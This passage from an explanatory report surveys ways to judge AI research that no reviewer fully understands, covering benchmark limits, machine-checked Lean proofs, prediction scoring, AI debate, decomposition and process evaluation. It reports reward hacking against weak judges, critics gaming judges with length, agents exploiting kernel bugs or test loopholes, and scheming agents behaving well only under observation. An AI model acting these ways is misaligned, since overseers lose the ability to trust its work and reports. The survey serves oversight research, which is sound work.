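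Longer tasks would help, but people have to attempt them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new tasks that take a person 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than $1 million. At the same rate, 50 tasks of about 160 hours each, or a month of full-time work, would require 16,000 hours and cost more than $5 million. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, models would go from 32-hour to 160-hour tasks in about nine months.

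The human times are uncertain too. On some tasks no person succeeded, so METR estimated how long a successful attempt would take. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with this and other uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether they did.

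The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with task length. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

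METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that real work is messier than the tasks in these tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google drew from internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

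The title of Naam's article is an overstatement, since a measure can be accurate for tidy tasks and still be a poor guide to untidy ones. The companies may also have defined tasks and success differently. But when two counts of what sounds like the same ability differ by a factor of 33, someone has to decide which is relevant.

METR has added tasks that require judgement, and these have a different weakness. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The comparison is informative as long as people are the better judges. If a model understood the arguments better than the people who set the standard, its correct answers could be marked wrong. TASTE would have the same problem, because experts also supply its reference answers.

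Reviewers can see confidential evidence and still be unsure what it means. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence of how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the analysis, which removes one of the main advantages of counting.

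### How the balance shifts

As agents come to know more than their reviewers, countable outcomes should matter more for tasks that have a checkable answer and are safe to try. If a new training script runs twice as fast and produces an equally good model, a laboratory can use it without understanding why it works. Experts would spend less time reading the agents' explanations and more time looking for loopholes in the test, because more capable agents will probably find more of them.

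Other claims, such as whether a research direction will succeed, are hard to judge now but safe to test later. Outcomes should gradually replace opinions for these claims too. A laboratory can record what experts and AI reviewers predict, run the experiments, and give more weight to those who turn out to be right. This is slow, and it works only if the laboratory also tries some of the ideas its reviewers disliked.

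Expert review remains more useful when research is partly meant to help people understand something or decide what they value. An explanation of how a model works is not much use to a safety team that can't follow it, even if an agent rates it highly. Experts can also say which questions matter to them. But they become less reliable judges of whether the explanation is true, especially if the agent has learned what persuades them.

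Both methods are less reliable for claims that are hard to supervise and unsafe to test, such as whether a much more capable model is scheming. A high score on another benchmark adds little evidence if that benchmark shares an assumption with the others. Expert approval is also weak evidence if the expert would have approved a subtly flawed version. Debate between AI systems, splitting a question into easier parts, and proof checking may eventually make some of these claims easier to judge. Until then, a laboratory like the one with ten favourable papers should put the risk at 5%, not 0.1%, and decide whether it is willing to deploy the model at that risk.

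## Ways to judge research that no reviewer fully understands

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long. Reading it at five seconds a line for 2,000 hours a year would take almost 12 years. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

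### Machine-checked proof

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so nobody had to follow the argument to check it. A Lean proof is so explicit that a small program called a kernel can check that every step follows from earlier ones. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written kernel checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

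The communities also checked that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. This was fairly easy, because the statement is in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves exactly matches Mathlib's statement. Several kernels then accepted the proof.

An agent could try to cheat by exploiting a bug in a kernel. Lean's creator writes that AI agents are very good at finding such bugs (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Lean therefore now includes con-leche, a kernel with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, assuming that set theory is consistent. Its developer has not seen any agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked to (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). That is a much better record than benchmarks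 or human reviewers have.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. An example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) translates this into Lean using the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The translation is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so this mistake would be noticed, but a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove than intended might not be.

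OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. About 290 of their theorems came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. Although OpenAI never claimed the code covered everything, a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

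Some statements are also very long. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that aren't all in Mathlib. Nobody is known to have checked all the definitions carefully.

A correct proof may not be much use to other mathematicians. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem probably has little lasting value, because mathematicians already believed the theorem and want code they can build on. They see more value in OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, because it settled whether a mostly incomprehensible written proof was right. But it did little to help people understand the result.

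Understanding the Riemann proof will also take longer than checking it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page draft guide written with three AI systems, reduces the result to 13 hypotheses. It doesn't fully prove any of them and relies on the Lean code for the rest.

In AI research, a machine-checked proof could show that a program never exceeds a memory limit or that a learning algorithm has some mathematical property. Proving that a model isn't scheming would require a formal definition of scheming, and it is hard to see how anyone would write one.

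### Prediction and replication

Most claims about AI models are about what the models do, so a judge can test a theory by asking it to predict results it could not have seen. The judge doesn't need to understand the theory. One common way to score such predictions is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. An agent that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. One that predicts 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.16. If it predicts 99% but is still right only 80% of the time, its score worsens to about 0.20. The score therefore penalises overconfidence, which is especially dangerous in a safety assessment.

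The results have to be new to the agent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. Otherwise the agent may reproduce the answer from its training data, as GPT-6 Astra apparently did with the training technique in InnovationEval.

In replication, another team or agent repeats the work. Running the same code again can expose a misreported number. Writing new code from the paper's description can also expose a bug, and using a different model or dataset tests whether the finding holds more widely. But none of this exposes a faulty conclusion drawn from correct results, like the one in the TabPFN paper.

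Some fields provide many more of these tests than others. Carlsmith credits much of science's success to experiments and formal methods, and notes that progress is harder where researchers lack them. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. AI researchers are better off because they can copy a model, change one part of it and run it again.

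A claim that a training method reduces deception implies a prediction about a model nobody has tried it on. An explanation of how a model does arithmetic implies a prediction about what will happen when researchers disable part of the model. But an argument about which values an AI system should have may not predict anything measurable. A claim about what a very capable model would do with a real chance to seize control is a prediction, but nobody can safely test it.

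Bowkis and colleagues consider training an agent to predict the results of honesty tests in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, even an agent that predicts their results perfectly may have learned only how models behave on those tests.

They also propose using prediction to reduce how much people have to read. One agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. The better its predictions, the more the new studies have preserved. People could then read the new studies closely, although accurate predictions wouldn't show that the original conclusions were correct.

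### Debate

When nobody can settle a claim by proof or experiment, someone has to judge the argument for it. Suppose the argument has 20 steps and a reviewer has a 95% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance of judging all 20 correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a capable opponent points out the faulty step, the reviewer can focus on that step and has a 95% chance of judging it correctly.

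In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using AI debate to judge work that no reviewer fully understands. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, picks the winner. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether AI debate helps people judge scientific and technological topics outside their expertise. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, up to 100 words per turn. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

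The starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers made sure that about half the participants held a false belief about the general topic. The debate group also had only about 90 people, so its final accuracy isn't clearly better than a coin toss. When the researchers combined people's answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy reached 65.3%. In a separate test, discussing the debate in groups didn't improve accuracy.

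AI judges started without planted beliefs and had mixed results:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss the debates. In one setup, each panel was three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to hold conflicting beliefs. A judge who alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while one who alone held the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Panels that combined different models showed the opposite pattern, which is a good reason not to build a panel from copies of one model.

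*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for mixed results like these. In its experiments, one model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. Debate helped in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

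Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first response, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. A laboratory could therefore start with one independent critique, which requires much less work than a full debate. However, five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and all the problems had answers that a computer could check.

Reviewers may do slightly better when they critique critiques of the work instead of the work itself. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people reviewed a small model's answers to mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. They were right 53.1% of the time when they critiqued its answers and 56.3% when they critiqued its critiques. The difference is small, and the model was much weaker than today's research agents.

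Debate may work once but stop working when a model is trained against the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer.

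The model's best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by training with a weak judge, a PGR of 0.45. The gain is modest, but avoiding the later decline in accuracy may matter more, because nobody could tell when to stop training on a task without known answers.

To get this result, the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think training critics to win debates will probably lead to this kind of gaming by default. A word limit reduces it but may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

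Debate can also fail when neither side can find the flaw. Suppose a debater claims that an enormous number is prime, and splits this into many smaller claims, each of which is that the number has no factor in a particular range. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the smaller claims must be false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them fast enough to show which claim is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol in which the opponent estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the false one. The proposal is theoretical, and applying it to research papers would be much messier than this example.

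### Decomposition

In decomposition, people or AI systems break a question into smaller ones, answer those separately and combine the answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this on 191 questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about. The model split each question into parts and answered them, and people answered the parts where its confidence was below 80%. The model then combined these answers into a final one.

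Accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than for people working alone on factual search questions, 18 points higher on very difficult academic questions and 25 points higher on questions about long texts. It was no higher on three tests of whether someone was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model broke down the topic of the conversation, which did little to show whether the speaker was lying. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use decomposition to detect scheming, although each category had few questions.

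Another approach divides a question between experts in different fields. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), no expert can identify the right answer, but each can rule out an option in their own field. If a question has k options and the experts rule out one wrong option at random, a model's accuracy is:

accuracy = 1 − (k − 1) × m

Here m is the share of the model's answers that the experts rule out. With four options and m at 10%, the model's estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%, even though nobody has identified the correct answers. But if experts tend to rule out the most obviously wrong option, which the model also avoids, the estimate will be too high. Research questions also rarely come with a list of possible answers.

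Decomposition can help people say what they want before an agent starts work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced open-ended instructions for building a website with a series of small choices. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of users' requirements included in the final specification rose from 36% to 55%. Most of the users were simulated, but a scientist could use a similar series of choices to define what would count as a successful study.

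The main objection to decomposition is that some of the smaller questions will be just as hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model bears on whether the next model is scheming. Experts may still disagree about this after settling every question about the code and data. Decomposition still helps if the smaller questions are easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often they are in alignment research.

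Combining the answers is difficult too. Debate usually treats an argument as a chain of deductions, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that may all depend on the same assumption. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could judge new research in string theory, even with AI debates and a long list of smaller questions. Expert physicists might be in the same position with research from an AI system far more capable than they are.

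Laboratories don't seem to rely on these protocols yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Judging the process

Proof checking, prediction and debate are all forms of what Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself. Process-focused evaluation examines whoever or whatever produced the work. For example, a physicist might judge a string theory textbook by checking the equations, while someone else might look at the authors' reputations and how carefully other physicists reviewed the book.

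People usually judge a claim by both its content and its source. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent it. The same alibi would be weaker evidence from a very capable AI system. Similarly, a reviewer who trusts a colleague to be honest can concentrate on accidental mistakes, but a reviewer who doesn't know what an agent is trying to do must also look for deliberate ones.

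Carlsmith describes two ways to learn about the process. One is to study how an agent's behaviour carries over from one kind of task to another. Researchers could train it on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems they can't check. The other is to examine the agent's internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do. With good enough tools, researchers might be able to tell that an agent was honestly trying to do good research even if they couldn't judge the research.

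Both approaches require a good understanding of the agent. If an agent makes no serious errors on 300 randomly chosen tasks that people can check, its error rate on tasks of that kind is probably below 1%. But an agent that is careful only when people can check its work would get the same result as one that is always careful. Researchers would need to know which kind of agent they had before relying on the result for tasks that people can't check.

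Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers would need either a theory that reliably predicts how training carries over to the difficult task, or a better way to judge that task directly. Carlsmith is more optimistic and thinks studying behaviour could be very informative even without good tools for looking inside the agent, as long as the agent isn't scheming. A scheming agent could behave well during the study to mislead the researchers. A laboratory therefore needs other good evidence that an agent isn't scheming before it can use behavioural evidence to trust the agent's safety research.

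### Comparing the methods

Researchers could compare many of these methods now on work of known quality. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts work that experts can judge easily, with the non-experts standing in for future reviewers who know less than the agents they supervise. One group could read only the paper, a second could also see an AI critique, a third could watch a debate, and a fourth could answer a list of smaller questions. The best method would be the one that most often led non-experts to the experts' verdict.

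Some of the material for a fair test already exists. The shadow evaluations produced two papers with detailed expert reviews, and ResearchArena has 117 papers that people checked against their code and logs. The test would also need some good papers.

Evaluators could test both agents and reviewers on finished research that is too recent to be in a model's training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from a partly completed project and comparing its progress with what the human researchers did next. Evaluators could also have teams of non-experts and agents try to solve the same problem under different systems of review, and see which system led to the correct result most often.

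Researchers could also test how well agents combine related evidence, such as safety papers that share an assumption. They could ask agents to forecast many sets of related events and check whether their combined probabilities were right, instead of scoring each forecast separately.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with the help of other agents. Repeating the contest with different review methods would show which kinds of error each method misses. The hidden errors could include mistakes in code, misleading comparisons and a flawed assumption shared by several otherwise sound papers.

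The teams would also need to record false alarms, because reviewers who reject sound papers as often as flawed ones can't tell them apart. Even a method that did well would have been tested only on errors that someone had thought to plant, so researchers should also include papers with accidental mistakes that were discovered only later.
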